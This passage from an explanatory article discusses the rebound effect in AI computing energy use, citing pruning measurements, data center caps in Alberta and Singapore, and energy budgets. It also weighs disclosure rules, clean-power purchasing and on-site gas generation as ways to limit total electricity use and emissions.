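Their measurements show how this could happen. Pruning cut the time of their ResNet-50 run by 40% but the energy by only 33%. A laboratory that kept its GPU busy for the same number of hours could therefore do about 1.67 times as many runs, and would use about 12% more electricity than before pruning.

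Wilson and colleagues respond that people must combine efficiency with deliberately changing how much they compute. This applies equally to better models and better hardware, so the rebound effect does not favour either side of the dispute. It depends only on whether a measure makes runs cheaper.

### What could hold the total down?

Some governments and grid operators have limited new data centers directly. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked to connect 16 GW of data centers, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW. Singapore paused new projects in 2019 but has since invited applications for another 200 MW.

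These limits restrict construction locally, but their effect on the global total is unknown. A company that cannot build in one place may build in another, and the IEA reports rapid growth in planned projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, led by Malaysia. Most governments are encouraging construction. At least 37 American states offer tax incentives for data centers, and the European Union wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years.

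A laboratory or company could decide in advance how much electricity it will use. In López-Rauhut and colleagues' scenario, a German server was busy for the same number of hours with the old GPU as with the new ones, but emitted 55% more with the new ones, so a budget in GPU-hours would not have limited its emissions. A budget in kilowatt-hours would have limited operational emissions, and each upgrade would have let the laboratory do more training within it. These results were calculated, not measured at a laboratory that adopted such a budget.

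Wilson and colleagues instead suggest that researchers should have to justify using large-scale data and get approval, as they do for health records, and delete the data after a set time. That would limit datasets, but a team could still train on a small dataset for as long as it liked.

Wilson and colleagues want standard rules for reporting resource use, and the IEA wants technology companies to disclose more about their electricity use. Such rules would help only if they covered total use. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt and NVIDIA's figure per petaflop both measure efficiency, so readers can't tell from either whether the company's products use more electricity each year. Wilson and colleagues present no evidence that disclosure alone leads people to compute less, although regulators would need the disclosed figures to enforce a cap or a budget.

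Cleaner electricity limits emissions without limiting use, and the scenarios suggest that it can greatly reduce the harm from a rebound. The extra work on the new GPUs added 8.9 tonnes of emissions in Poland but only 0.3 tonnes in Sweden. However, the Swedish server's operational water use, weighted by scarcity, more than tripled. Clean power at the laboratory also would not reduce the impact of making new hardware.

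A company can also buy clean power while its data centers run largely on fossil fuels. Since 2025, NVIDIA has bought enough clean power to match all the electricity used in the operations it controls, and many of its customers buy it too. But Guidi and colleagues traced the power plants on the grids that serve large American data centers and found that almost 60% of the electricity came from fossil fuels. It emitted 52% more CO2 per kilowatt-hour than the national average.

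Some data center developers are building their own fossil-fuel plants because connecting to the grid takes too long. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation to supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. For a reliable supply, developers must install 30–70% more generating capacity than the data center needs.
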